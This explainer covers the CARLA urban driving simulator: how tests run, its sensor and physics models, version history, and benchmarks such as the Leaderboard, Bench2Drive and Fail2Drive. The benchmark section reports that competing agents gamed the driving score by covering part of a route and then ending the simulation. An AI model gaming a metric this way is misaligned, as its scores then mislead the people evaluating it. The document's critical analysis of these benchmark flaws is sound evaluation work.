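# Open urban driving simulators such as CARLA as testbeds for adversarial and safety evaluation

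## What an open urban driving simulator is and how CARLA runs a test

An urban driving simulator is a program that creates a virtual city, with streets, buildings, traffic and weather, and places in it a car controlled by self-driving software. The software receives camera images and distance measurements much like those of a physical car, and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. Nobody gets hurt when the car crashes, and a researcher can rerun the same situation with a single detail changed. "Open" means that anyone may download the program, read its code and alter it. The main example is CARLA (short for "Car Learning to Act"), which researchers at Intel Labs, the Toyota Research Institute and the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona first released in November 2017. It was at version 1.0 in late 2026.

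The ego vehicle is the car, simulated or real, driven by the software under test. The driving agent is all the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking, including any rules and controllers around its neural networks. A scenario is a scripted traffic situation with adjustable parameters, such as a pedestrian's speed and starting point. An infraction is a collision or traffic violation that a benchmark records and penalises.

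### Why researchers wanted one

In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) first argue for a new simulator on the grounds of cost. Equipping and operating even one robotic car takes more money and staff than most research groups have. A single car would also encounter too few of the situations that matter most for safety, because they are rare, such as road works, an accident ahead, or a driver on the wrong side of the road. Some situations are also too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a moving car.

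Researchers had trained driving software in simulation since the early days of the field, but the available programs were poorly suited to city driving. TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, had no pedestrians, intersections, cross traffic or traffic rules. Commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V had convincing cities, and vision researchers had already taken training images from them, but the games' code was closed. Researchers using them had little freedom to choose the car's sensors or script situations, and they got no detailed record of traffic violations.

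CARLA's developers built it as an open-source layer over Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine that supplies the rendering and physics. They also employed digital artists to model the buildings, vehicles and pedestrians from scratch, so that other groups could reuse these models as freely as the code.

The first version of CARLA had narrower uses than researchers later found for it. Looking back after a year, the developer germanros (2018) described it in *CARLA 0.9.1* as "a humble simulator" for learning to drive from camera images and for collecting data. Much of what a safety test now relies on, including lidar, radar and tools for scripting scenarios, came later.

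### Modular and end-to-end agents

A modular agent splits driving into separate perception, planning and control parts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built one for their 2017 paper. Its perception network assigned every pixel of the camera image to one of five classes, such as road, lane marking or moving object, while another network detected whether an intersection was near. A rule-based planner then selected one of five states, such as following the road or stopping for a hazard, and set out points for the car to pass through. A PID controller operated the steering and pedals, with a target speed of 20 km/h. This standard feedback formula corrects for the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. A tester can inspect what each part of a modular agent passes to the next. If the car hits a pedestrian, for example, the pixel labels show whether the perception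 network missed the person or the planner failed to stop for someone the network had detected.

In an end-to-end agent, a neural network maps sensor data to a planned path or to control commands. One of the agents in the same paper learned from about 14 hours of human driving. It took in a forward camera image of 200 by 88 pixels, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and put out steering, throttle and brake. There are no pixel labels in the middle for a tester to inspect, so the evidence about such an agent comes mostly from how the whole car behaves. (The paper compared these two agents with a third, which learned by trial and error, mainly to show what the simulator could do.)

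### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

CARLA is designed mainly for closed-loop tests, in which the agent's actions change what it sees next. If the agent steers slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the lane from the shifted position, and the agent must correct the error or drift further, perhaps into oncoming traffic.

In an open-loop test, a tester compares the agent's outputs with a recording, and the outputs have no effect on it. The agent receives images from a drive by a human, proposes a path, and then receives the next recorded image whatever it proposed. Such tests are cheap and use real images, but they need some measure of how good a proposed path is. An early choice was the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between planned and recorded positions at the same moments:

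ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ |pₜ − rₜ|

Here pₜ is the planned position at moment t, rₜ the recorded one, and T the number of moments. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by an autonomous-driving research group, shows that a change of speed within the lane can produce a larger error than a swerve off the road, so the worse behaviour can get the better score.

For example, suppose the human driver went straight ahead at 10 metres per second for four seconds. A plan that stays in the lane at 8 metres per second falls 2, 4, 6 and then 8 metres behind, for an average displacement error (ADE) of 5 metres. A plan that keeps pace but drifts sideways by a metre each second ends up four metres to the side, on the pavement or in the opposite lane. Its errors are only 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, so it gets a better ADE of 2.5 metres.

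NAVSIM, an earlier tool from KE:SAI researchers, is a compromise between the distance measure and closed-loop testing. It starts from real recorded scenes, simulates the agent's planned path for a few seconds without letting it replan, and measures safety, comfort and progress. This avoids the worst fault of the distance measure, but only a closed-loop test can show whether an agent would recover from its own mistakes over a whole drive.

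### One test, step by step

CARLA runs as two programs, a server and a client. The server simulates the world and renders the sensor data. The client, usually a Python script, connects the driving agent to the server and sends the test instructions. The script first loads a map, sets the weather, places the ego vehicle at its starting point with its sensors attached, and adds other vehicles and pedestrians. A seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, lets the tester reproduce the same traffic.

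The script also sets how simulated time advances. Simulated time need not keep pace with real time, since the server may take a few milliseconds or much longer to compute one step. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* gives an example in which each step covers a fixed 0.05 seconds, so twenty steps make up one simulated second and a car at 36 km/h moves half a metre per step. The test then repeats the following cycle.

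1. The client sends a "tick", a message that releases the next step.
2. The server moves the world forward by 0.05 seconds. It applies the latest commands to the ego vehicle and calculates the physics in shorter substeps, by default no longer than 0.01 seconds, which makes five per step. The other road users move according to their own scripts.
3. The sensors on the ego vehicle produce their readings, each stamped with a frame number and the simulated time, and the server sends them to the client.
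4. The agent works out its response, and the client returns it as numbers: steering from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), throttle and brake from 0 to 1.
5. Detectors log any infraction. The collision detector, for instance, registers the time, the object that the car struck and the force of the impact.

The cycle ends when the car reaches its destination or runs out of time. In the 2017 experiments, the simulator logged collisions without ending the drive.

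CARLA pauses before each tick only in synchronous mode, which the tester has to switch on. By default it runs asynchronously, so the server computes steps as fast as it can, whether or not the agent has finished with the last one. If the agent is slow, sensor readings pile up and some get lost or mixed up. With several sensors, the tester cannot tell whether the data all come from the same moment, since camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late. The default time step also varies with the speed of the computer, so two laboratories with different hardware would in effect run different tests.

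According to CARLA's documentation for the 0.9 series, a script that needs to repeat a run exactly must use a fixed time step and turn on synchronous mode before it loads the world. It must also reload the world before every run, send commands in batches so that an overloaded server does not lose any, and seed the Traffic Manager, the component that drives the other cars. Under these conditions, the developers promise the same physics and collisions each time. This promise covers only the simulator, so an agent whose own calculations vary slightly from run to run can still drive differently.

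Synchronous mode leaves out the agent's reaction time, which is a drawback for safety work. The simulated world stands still while the agent computes, so an agent that needs half a second per decision meets the same traffic as one that needs a hundredth of a second. On a real road at 36 km/h, the slower agent's car would travel five metres before it responded. A tester who wants to include reaction time has to add the delay separately.

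### Sensors

How far a result carries over to a physical car depends a good deal on the sensor models. CARLA's *Sensors reference* describes how these models work in the 0.9 series, and the details show where they simplify real sensors.

The camera image is a frame from the game engine, by default 800 by 600 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. The engine can add the effects of a physical lens and image sensor, including darkened corners, grain, glare around bright lights and an exposure that adapts slowly to the dark. These effects make the image look more like a photograph, but they do not by themselves reproduce the camera on any particular car. According to CARLA's home page, version 1.0 added cameras that trace light through models of real lenses, and camera profiles calibrated against real automotive datasets.

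Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. CARLA imitates it by ray casting: for each laser, the server follows a straight line out from the sensor and records the point where the line meets an object. With the default 32 lasers and 56,000 points per second, each laser contributes about 87 points to a step of 0.05 seconds. The strength of the returning signal falls with distance according to

I = e^(−a·d)

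where d is the distance in metres and a is the attenuation by the atmosphere, 0.004 by default. An object 100 metres away thus returns about 67 per cent of the signal. The formula has no term for the surface, so a matt black car and a reflective road sign at the same distance give the same intensity.

The lidar model imitates losses by discarding 45 per cent of its points at random by default, and then some of the weaker ones. It can add noise to the measured distance, but not to the direction of each ray. It also captures all the points in one measurement at a single instant, whereas a physical lidar keeps turning while the car and the traffic move.

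CARLA's radar model is the crudest of its main sensor models. It casts rays into a cone ahead of the car, 30 degrees wide and 100 metres long by default, and returns the position and relative speed of whatever they hit. *CARLA——Sensors in CARLA*, a Chinese-language text that appears to transcribe a talk by one of the developers, says the model is not physically accurate because it calculates neither scattering nor how different materials respond to radar. Physical radars pick up echoes that have bounced off several surfaces and sometimes report objects that are not there, so a test with this model reveals little about how an agent handles such readings.

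By default, CARLA adds no noise to satellite positioning, motion sensor readings or lidar distances. An agent that drives with these settings therefore measures its position and movement more exactly than any physical car can.

### Physics, traffic, weather and maps

Vehicle physics affects whether a late reaction ends in a near miss or a collision because it determines braking distance and grip. Dosovitskiy and colleagues based the simulated traffic on Unreal's standard vehicle model and adjusted its parameters for realism. In the developers' trials, speed and vertical acceleration began to deviate once physics substeps grew longer than 0.01 seconds.

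In 2017, CARLA's simulated drivers followed lanes, obeyed traffic lights and speed limits, and chose a direction at intersections. Vehicles and pedestrians could detect and avoid one another. The Traffic Manager began controlling the cars in version 0.9.7, released in December 2019. Traffic this orderly seldom produces the mistakes a safety test needs, such as a car running a red light. Testers have to script them, often with ScenarioRunner, a companion tool the project introduced in 2018.

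CARLA's first release offered nine weather conditions, which differed in cloud, rain and puddles. Each could be run at midday or sunset, for 18 combinations. A tester could switch between them without changing anything else, which no road test allows. Weather settings do not automatically affect every sensor. The lidar's atmospheric attenuation, for example, is set separately, so a tester who wants fog to affect both the camera and the lidar should check both.

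CARLA's maps have grown from two small towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road, to 15 maps in version 1.0, some of them kilometres long. Each modern map has two layers: the 3D models that the cameras record and a description of the road network in a standard format called OpenDRIVE. The lane-crossing detector uses only the road description, so where the two layers disagree, it can log the crossing of a line that is not visible on the road. Infraction counts can therefore include errors caused by the map rather than the agent.

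### Ground truth

Ground truth is the exact state of the simulated world, available at every step. It includes the distance and object class of every pixel, the position and outline of every vehicle and pedestrian, the state of every traffic light, and the share of the ego vehicle that overlaps the opposite lane. The server already needs most of this information to draw the scene.

A real car has to infer its surroundings from imperfect sensors, so it has no exact record of where every pedestrian is. Researchers who work with road recordings usually pay people to label the objects afterwards, which is slow and adds more errors.

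Ground truth from the simulator provides an exact basis for scoring and labels for training vision networks without manual annotation. It also helps locate faults. Dosovitskiy and colleagues called the true depth and class images "pseudo-sensors" and intended them for experiments that separate perception from the rest of driving. If an agent hits a pedestrian when using its own perception network but stops in time when given the true labels, the fault lies in perception. Ground truth can also make a test misleading, because an agent that reads it while driving has an advantage it would not have on a real road. Readers of any CARLA study should therefore check which inputs the agent had.

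### Versions

Most published studies use a release from the 0.9 series, which began in July 2018 with a redesigned programming interface. The table lists the releases that changed test conditions the most, with dates mostly from CARLA's own release list.

| Version | Date | Engine | Main changes for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | November 2017 | Unreal Engine 4 | Cameras, depth and class images, two towns |
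| 0.8.0 | March 2018 | Unreal Engine 4.18 | Lidar |
| 0.9.0 | July 2018 | Unreal Engine 4 | New interface, several clients at once |
| 0.9.7 | December 2019 | Unreal Engine 4 | Traffic Manager, radar, motion sensors |
| 0.9.11 | December 2020 | Unreal Engine 4 | Repeatable behaviour of the Traffic Manager |
| 0.10.0 | December 2024 | Unreal Engine 5.5 | New rendering and physics, rebuilt Town 10 |
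| 0.9.16 | September 2025 | Unreal Engine 4.26 | Links to NVIDIA's NuRec and Cosmos |
| 1.0 | By November 2026 | Unreal Engine 5.8 | Fifteen maps, lens models, built-in Autoware support |

Outside contributors shaped several of these steps. The user community contributed the lidar in CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018). The move to Unreal Engine 5 began as a joint project with Neya Systems, a developer of off-road autonomous vehicles. According to CARLA (2024), the purpose was to create a virtual testbed for a US military research contest in medical triage. City driving simulation also benefited from the better graphics, though it was not the immediate reason for the work.

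For a time CARLA had two parallel version lines, so a higher version number does not always mean a later release. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced the new engine. Nine months later, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) presented another version on the old engine, with tools that build scenes from recorded drives or restyle the simulator's images.

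CARLA 1.0 was in use by mid-November 2026. On 17 November, TIER IV (2026), the Japanese company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced that it had contributed to Autoware support in the release. Version 1.0 also restored the maps missing from 0.10.0. AI coding assistants can now do much of the work around a test, from installing the simulator to writing and running scenarios, by following procedures in CARLA's documentation.

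Results from CARLA are specific to the version used. According to CARLA's release notes, version 0.10.0 replaced the PhysX physics library with Chaos, changed the lighting, and rebuilt Town 10 with potholes, speed bumps and uneven surfaces. Stopping distances measured in Town 10 in versions 0.9.15 and 0.10.0 therefore come from different physics and different roads. An image that misled a camera network under the old lighting needs to be tested again under the new lighting. Smaller changes can matter too. For example, the lidar's range setting was in centimetres up to version 0.9.6 and has been in metres since, so an old script can set the range to a hundred times the intended value without any warning.

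### Other open simulators

CARLA has had several open alternatives, and two of the best known are no longer under development. Microsoft released AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars that ran on Unreal Engine like CARLA, in 2017 and announced in 2022 that it would archive the project. LG Electronics built LGSVL on the Unity game engine and connected it to complete driving software such as Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, but suspended active development at the start of 2022. Studies on either simulator remain valid for what they tested, but repeating them means using unmaintained software.

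AWSIM, a Unity simulator that TIER IV built for Autoware, remains in use. In *Development of a High-Fidelity Simulation of Silesia Ring with ROS 2 Integration*, Krecht (2026) used it to reproduce a racetrack and an efficiency-contest car with its lidar, stereo camera and positioning sensors, and checked the model against data from the physical vehicle. MetaDrive is a lightweight academic simulator from 2021 whose code is still openly available. It generates many road layouts automatically and trades visual detail for speed, which suits it to training agents by trial and error.

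Newer projects such as OpenGigaflow go further in that direction. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues write that it appears to be the fastest open-source simulator of traffic behaviour. It computes 10.5 million agent steps per second on eight graphics cards. Its agents learn by driving among one another on CARLA's maps.

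## Benchmark routes: how driving agents are scored and how far the scores can be trusted

Many CARLA studies test driving agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of routes, traffic situations and scoring rules that lets research groups compare their results. The scoring rules matter as much as the routes because they determine, for example, whether an agent that hits a pedestrian and keeps driving ranks above one that stops halfway.

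### The first comparison, in 2017

Dosovitskiy and colleagues published the first CARLA results together with the simulator. They tested a modular agent, an end-to-end agent trained to imitate human drivers, and a third agent that used reinforcement learning. The third trained by trial and error for the equivalent of 12 days of non-stop driving. It gained points for speed and progress and lost them for collisions and for straying onto the pavement or into the opposite lane.

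Each agent had four tasks: drive straight ahead, make one turn, find its way across an empty town, and do the same among cars and pedestrians. All three had learned in Town 1, in four kinds of weather. The researchers tested them in Town 1 and Town 2, in the original four kinds of weather and two new ones, with 25 drives for each combination of task, town and weather set. A drive succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time the best path would take at 10 km/h. The table gives success rates in per cent, in the order modular / imitation / reinforcement.

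| Task | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98 / 95 / 89 | 100 / 98 / 86 | 92 / 97 / 74 | 50 / 80 / 68 |
| One turn | 82 / 89 / 34 | 95 / 90 / 16 | 61 / 59 / 12 | 50 / 48 / 20 |
| Navigation | 80 / 86 / 14 | 94 / 84 / 2 | 24 / 40 / 3 | 47 / 44 / 6 |
| Navigation with traffic | 77 / 83 / 7 | 89 / 82 / 2 | 24 / 38 / 2 | 44 / 42 / 4 |

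A new town was much harder for the agents than new weather. On the hardest task, the imitation agent's success rate barely changed in new weather (83 to 82 per cent) but fell to 38 per cent in the new town. The researchers attribute this to the agents having trained in several kinds of weather but only one town, and to Town 2's different textures and 3D models. The new weather was a small sample of only two conditions, and the modular agent even did better in it than in the training weather because its perception network happened to cope well with those two.

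These success rates are a poor measure of safety. An agent could ignore traffic lights and speed limits, or even have a collision, and still complete a drive successfully. The paper reports infractions separately, as the average distance between them, and ranking the agents by this measure can give a different order. In the training conditions with traffic, the imitation agent succeeded more often than the modular one, but it hit a pedestrian every 6.35 km on average, compared with every 18.9 km for the modular agent. In the new town, these distances fell to 1.88 km for the imitation agent and 1.40 km for the modular one.

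### The CARLA Leaderboard and its driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition run by the project, gives each driving agent a single score that combines progress and infractions. Teams can submit an agent up to 20 times a month, and the organisers run it on a standard cloud computer. The routes cover motorways, city streets, residential districts and country roads, by day and night, in rain and fog. The agent meets scripted hazards from a classification by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, including merging traffic, roundabouts, pedestrians, cyclists and emergency vehicles.

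The agent gets its route as a list of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, each with an instruction such as "turn left". The current rules allow up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, and a separate track adds a detailed road map. Agents may not read the simulator's ground truth, and teams that try face a ban. A drive ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or does nothing for 180 simulated seconds.

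The main measure is the driving score. For each route it is

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the agent completed and P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines the penalty as a product:

P = Πⱼ pⱼ^(nⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and pⱼ the multiplier for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps this formula and adds penalties for blocking an emergency vehicle, for failing to get past a hazard within four minutes and for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with a sum in the denominator:

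P = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ cⱼ·nⱼ)

| Infraction | Multiplier p in 1.0 | Multiplier p in 2.0 | Coefficient c in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | none | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
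| Hazard not passed in time | none | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Driving too slowly | none | as low as 0.70 | up to 0.40 |

Suppose one agent finishes its route but hits a pedestrian and runs a red light. Under the original formula, its penalty is 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35, so it scores 35. Another agent stops halfway without an infraction and scores 50. Most people would agree that a stationary car is better than one that has hit somebody, but the second agent has not shown it can handle the rest of the route, and a car that stops permanently in a traffic lane is also a hazard.

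According to CARLA's announcement of version 2.1 for March 2025, competing teams had found that the best strategy was often to cover part of the route and then make the simulation end. The table shows the score after each collision for an agent that hits another vehicle once in every fifth of the route.

| Share of route covered | Collisions so far | Score in 1.0 and 2.0 | Score in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
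| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

Under the old formula, the agent lowers its score by driving on past the second collision, because each further collision cuts the whole score by 40 per cent while each further stretch of road adds proportionally less. Under the new formula, an agent with a steady rate of infractions always raises its score by continuing. A first infraction lowers the score about as much as before (one vehicle collision now multiplies it by 0.59 instead of 0.60), so the two versions differ mainly for agents with several infractions. The organisers advise against comparing scores from 2.0 and 2.1, although the routes and hazards are the same.

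Even with this change, an agent that could tell a collision was likely ahead could still gain by stopping early. In the earlier example, finishing the route now scores 100 / (1 + 1.0 + 0.4) = 41.7, still less than the 50 for stopping halfway.

Different kinds of driving can also earn the same score. In all three versions, a score of 50 can mean half a route without an infraction or a full route with one injured pedestrian. Under the original multipliers, running two red lights (0.49) lowered the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian (0.50). The deduction also does not depend on the speed of the impact. The Leaderboard reports each type of infraction per kilometre as well, and those counts are more useful than the score for a safety assessment. Researchers still use the score to measure the effect of attacks. In *AD²*, for example, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) manipulated agents'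 camera images and cut driving scores by up to 99 per cent.

### Bench2Drive and the best current results

Leaderboard routes are long, and researchers cannot tell from a low score which hazard caused it. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark from 2024, uses 220 short routes, about 150 metres each, with one hazard per route. It has become the usual closed-loop test for end-to-end agents. Its own training data consist of 2 million labelled frames from 10,000 short clips, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The clips cover 44 kinds of scenario in 12 towns and 23 weather conditions. As *BLUE* (2026) describes, the benchmark groups these scenarios under five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

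Bench2Drive's main measures are the success rate, the share of routes that the agent completes in time without an infraction, and a driving score that uses the older, multiplicative penalty. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Bench2Drive, unlike the Leaderboard, does not deduct points for slow driving but reports speed relative to traffic as a separate "efficiency" figure. An overcautious agent can therefore keep a high driving score.

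*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reran eight published agents on all 220 routes. Its October 2026 results include the highest scores in the table below. PDM-Lite and CaRL read ground truth from the simulator, so their scores can't be compared with those of agents that must interpret sensor data.

| Agent | Input | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
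| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | Ground truth | 96.59 | 91.19 |
| TFv6 | Camera and lidar | 94.47 | 85.91 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 87.68 | 71.23 |
| SparseDriveV2 | Sensors | 87.17 | 70.00 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | Ground truth | 81.82 | 57.27 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 75.33 | 51.14 |
| VAD, corrected test | Cameras | 46.18 | 17.89 |
| UniAD, corrected test | Six cameras | 37.58 | 10.96 |

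TFv6, the latest TransFuser agent, scores within about two points of the rule-based program that is given the location of everything. The driving score has little room left to rise, though TFv6 still fails about one route in seven.

An agent that scores well on short routes can score poorly on long ones. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres with 5 to 21 hazards each. It lists SimLingo, which builds on a model trained on images and text, at 85.1 on Bench2Drive but only 13.11 on the long routes. SimLingo completed none of the long routes successfully and covered less than a fifth of the distance on average. The paper's own agent, which learned first by imitation and then by trial and error inside CARLA, scored 86.8 on Bench2Drive and 39.89 on the long routes.

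Part of this drop is expected because longer routes contain more hazards. If an agent had a 67.3 per cent chance of getting past each hazard, which is SimLingo's success rate in the same Bench2Drive table, and the hazards were independent, it would get past five in a row only 14 per cent of the time. Penalties also accumulate over a long drive, and a small steering error that does no harm in 150 metres has more time to grow. Since real trips are much longer than either kind of route, a Bench2Drive score is best read as a measure of how an agent copes with one known type of hazard at a time.

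### When the test software helps to drive

The rerun also revealed faults in Bench2Drive's software. Many end-to-end agents output a planned path, and a controller supplied with the benchmark turns it into steering. This controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about four metres ahead on the agent's path, and another towards the next target point on the prescribed route. It uses the second angle if that angle is smaller or if the car has drifted far from its path. The rule was meant to smooth out noise, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that in some scenarios it overrode the agent in more than half of all frames.

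They switched the override off and tested two well-known camera-based agents, UniAD and VAD, on a ten-route subset that developers often use. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and its success rate fell from 30 per cent to zero. VAD's driving score barely changed, from 52.37 to 52.49. The researchers also built a dummy agent that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the target points. It scored 48.57, less than five points below UniAD and VAD in the standard test.

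A car that cannot see can therefore earn nearly half the available points on these ten routes, so a score in that range is not evidence of perception. Each route is worth ten percentage points of success rate, but UniAD's score fell too far for one unlucky route to explain. Of the eight agents in the rerun, only UniAD and VAD pass their paths to this controller, so the fault does not explain the high scores of TFv6 or SimLingo.

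A mismatch in the route instructions affected the same two agents, UniAD and VAD. During training, the target point was about 5 metres ahead of the car. In the test, the median distance for UniAD was 64.6 metres, so its instructions were unlike any it had trained on. With distances close to those in training, UniAD's score on the ten routes recovered to 26.06 and VAD's rose to 59.32. The researchers did not check whether the other six agents have the same mismatch.

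Bench2Drive's comfort measure had a more basic flaw, which was that a stationary car always passed. The measure splits a drive into one-second pieces and counts those in which acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning stay within limits. Errors in units and sampling rates also made moving cars fail limits that a human driver would meet. Across the eight agents, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary, so the agents that got stuck most often scored as the most comfortable. A version that scores each stretch of road instead of each second reduced the correlation to 0.06.

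### Fail2Drive: the same place with one thing changed

Bench2Drive tests agents on the kinds of scenario they trained on, so an agent may pass because it has learned to avoid obstacles or because it has learned what CARLA's roadworks look like. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate these explanations. It has 100 pairs of short routes in Town 13, a 100-square-kilometre map. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario. The other has the same location, road layout and traffic, with one change, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian or a construction site without its warning sign. The 17 types of altered scenario are all new to CARLA.

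Pairing an altered route with its unaltered version helps identify why an agent failed. If an agent crashes into an unfamiliar obstacle on a bend with oncoming traffic, the obstacle, the bend or the traffic could have caused it. The unaltered route has the same bend and traffic, so if the agent repeatedly handles that route but crashes on the altered one, the obstacle is the likely cause. The comparison also accounts for general driving ability, since a poor agent does badly on both routes.

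Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned agents, each with three random seeds. The last column of the table shows the drop relative to the unaltered routes.

| Agent | Input | Success, unaltered (%) | Success, altered (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
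| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Ground truth | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | Ground truth | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

The learned agents' success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent. The researchers also extended the rule-based PDM-Lite to handle the new scenarios. This version, PDMLite-F2D, passed nearly all of them, so the altered routes are not simply impossible.

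How far the agents' scores fell depended heavily on the kind of change. The measure here is the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, an average that is low if either number is low. For the four strongest learned agents, it fell by only 7.2 per cent when the reason to brake looked unusual, for example when snow or stickers covered part of a stop sign. It fell by about 34 per cent when the agent had to steer around an unfamiliar object, and by 53.6 per cent when the situation called for behaviour that CARLA's training data rarely contain, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

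Individual cases suggest what the agents had learned instead. PlanT 2.0 gets the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it cannot fail to detect one. Its combined score at construction sites fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than to a blocked lane. TransFuser++'s score dropped to zero when they removed the sign. In another scenario, a wall stood across the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road on it. The scores of all four agents fell from about 100 to zero, even though TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the distance to the wall regardless of the photograph.

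An agent can lose points without making a dangerous mistake. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of drives when the signs were altered. It still recognised the signs, but CARLA penalised it for stopping too far from the line.

The relative drop can mislead as a measure of quality. Orion has the smallest drop among the learned agents but passes fewer altered routes than SimLingo, which has one of the largest drops. The average also depends on the mix of scenarios the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how often an agent would fail on real roads. They claim only that robustness in CARLA is necessary, but not sufficient, for robustness on the road. That seems right for the failures where the agent ignored a large, plainly visible object. It is less certain for failures that depend on how CARLA's models look, since an agent trained on real images would have learned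 different cues.

### Self-play without cameras

Some of the longest distances between accidents come from self-play, in which many copies of an agent drive among one another and learn from the outcome, without human examples. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained an agent this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics cards. They report that this single agent outperformed the best previous specialists on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of the datasets that come with them. nuPlan and Waymax use recorded real traffic.

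OpenGigaflow makes this kind of training available to other groups. Its high speed shows how fast it computes, not how well its agents drive.

Such speeds are possible because the simulators do not render the scene. As *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) explains, they represent the world as objects such as vehicles and lanes instead of raw sensor data. The tests therefore assume that perception works and cover decisions in traffic, such as when to merge or give way. An agent never has to pick out a pedestrian in dark clothing or notice that rain has blurred a camera, and an image that misleads a vision network has no effect on it.

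In the 2017 CARLA experiment, the modular agent did poorly in the new town mainly because its perception network sometimes failed to find a drivable path. Without one, the planner and controller could not navigate sensibly.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* also cites GIGAFLOW's best-known figure, more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. This figure comes from self-play, in which the other road users were also trained agents. They had learned to avoid one another, and there were no drunk or distracted drivers or children running into the road. The result shows that the trained agents can share a road with very few accidents, but it is weaker evidence of how they would drive among people. The paper describes the aim of deploying a similar system on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, where it would have to deal with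 both perception and human drivers.

### Variation between runs

The same agent can get a different score when it drives the same routes again, partly because of the simulator. CARLA did not have full physics determinism in synchronous mode until version 0.9.12, released in August 2021 (corkyw10, 2021, *CARLA 0.9.12 Release*). Older releases remain in use. For instance, Sahu and colleagues ran their 2026 experiments on version 0.9.10.1.

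Even with repeatable physics, a different traffic seed or small variations in the agent's calculations can change the car's path. Software crashes add to the problem. Shi and colleagues saw the CARLA server fail often while training their agent, and the Leaderboard repeats a route after such a crash. Training is also partly random, so two networks trained in the same way on the same data may drive differently.

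Early figures suggest that how much scores vary between runs depends on the task. CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018) gives results for the 2017 tasks over three runs. For the imitation agent, the standard deviation (the typical distance of a run from the average) was at most 3.4 percentage points in 15 of 16 conditions. In the other, navigation in a new town and new weather, it was 6.6 points around an average of 57. The release also reports that the agent succeeded 53 per cent of the time in the new town with traffic, compared with 38 per cent in the 2017 paper. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, which is about five times the standard deviation for that condition. The simulator, the agent or the test had probably changed between the two.

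Published scores for recent agents also differ between papers. SimLingo has a driving score of 85.1 and a success rate of 67.3 per cent in the table by Shi and colleagues, but 87.68 and 71.23 per cent in the rerun by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues. Orion's driving score was lower in the rerun, at 75.33 instead of 77.7. Differences of two or three points between papers are therefore weak evidence that one agent drives better than another. Shi and colleagues' own agent has a success rate of 69.5 per cent against 69.1 for HiP-AD, a difference of one route in 220.

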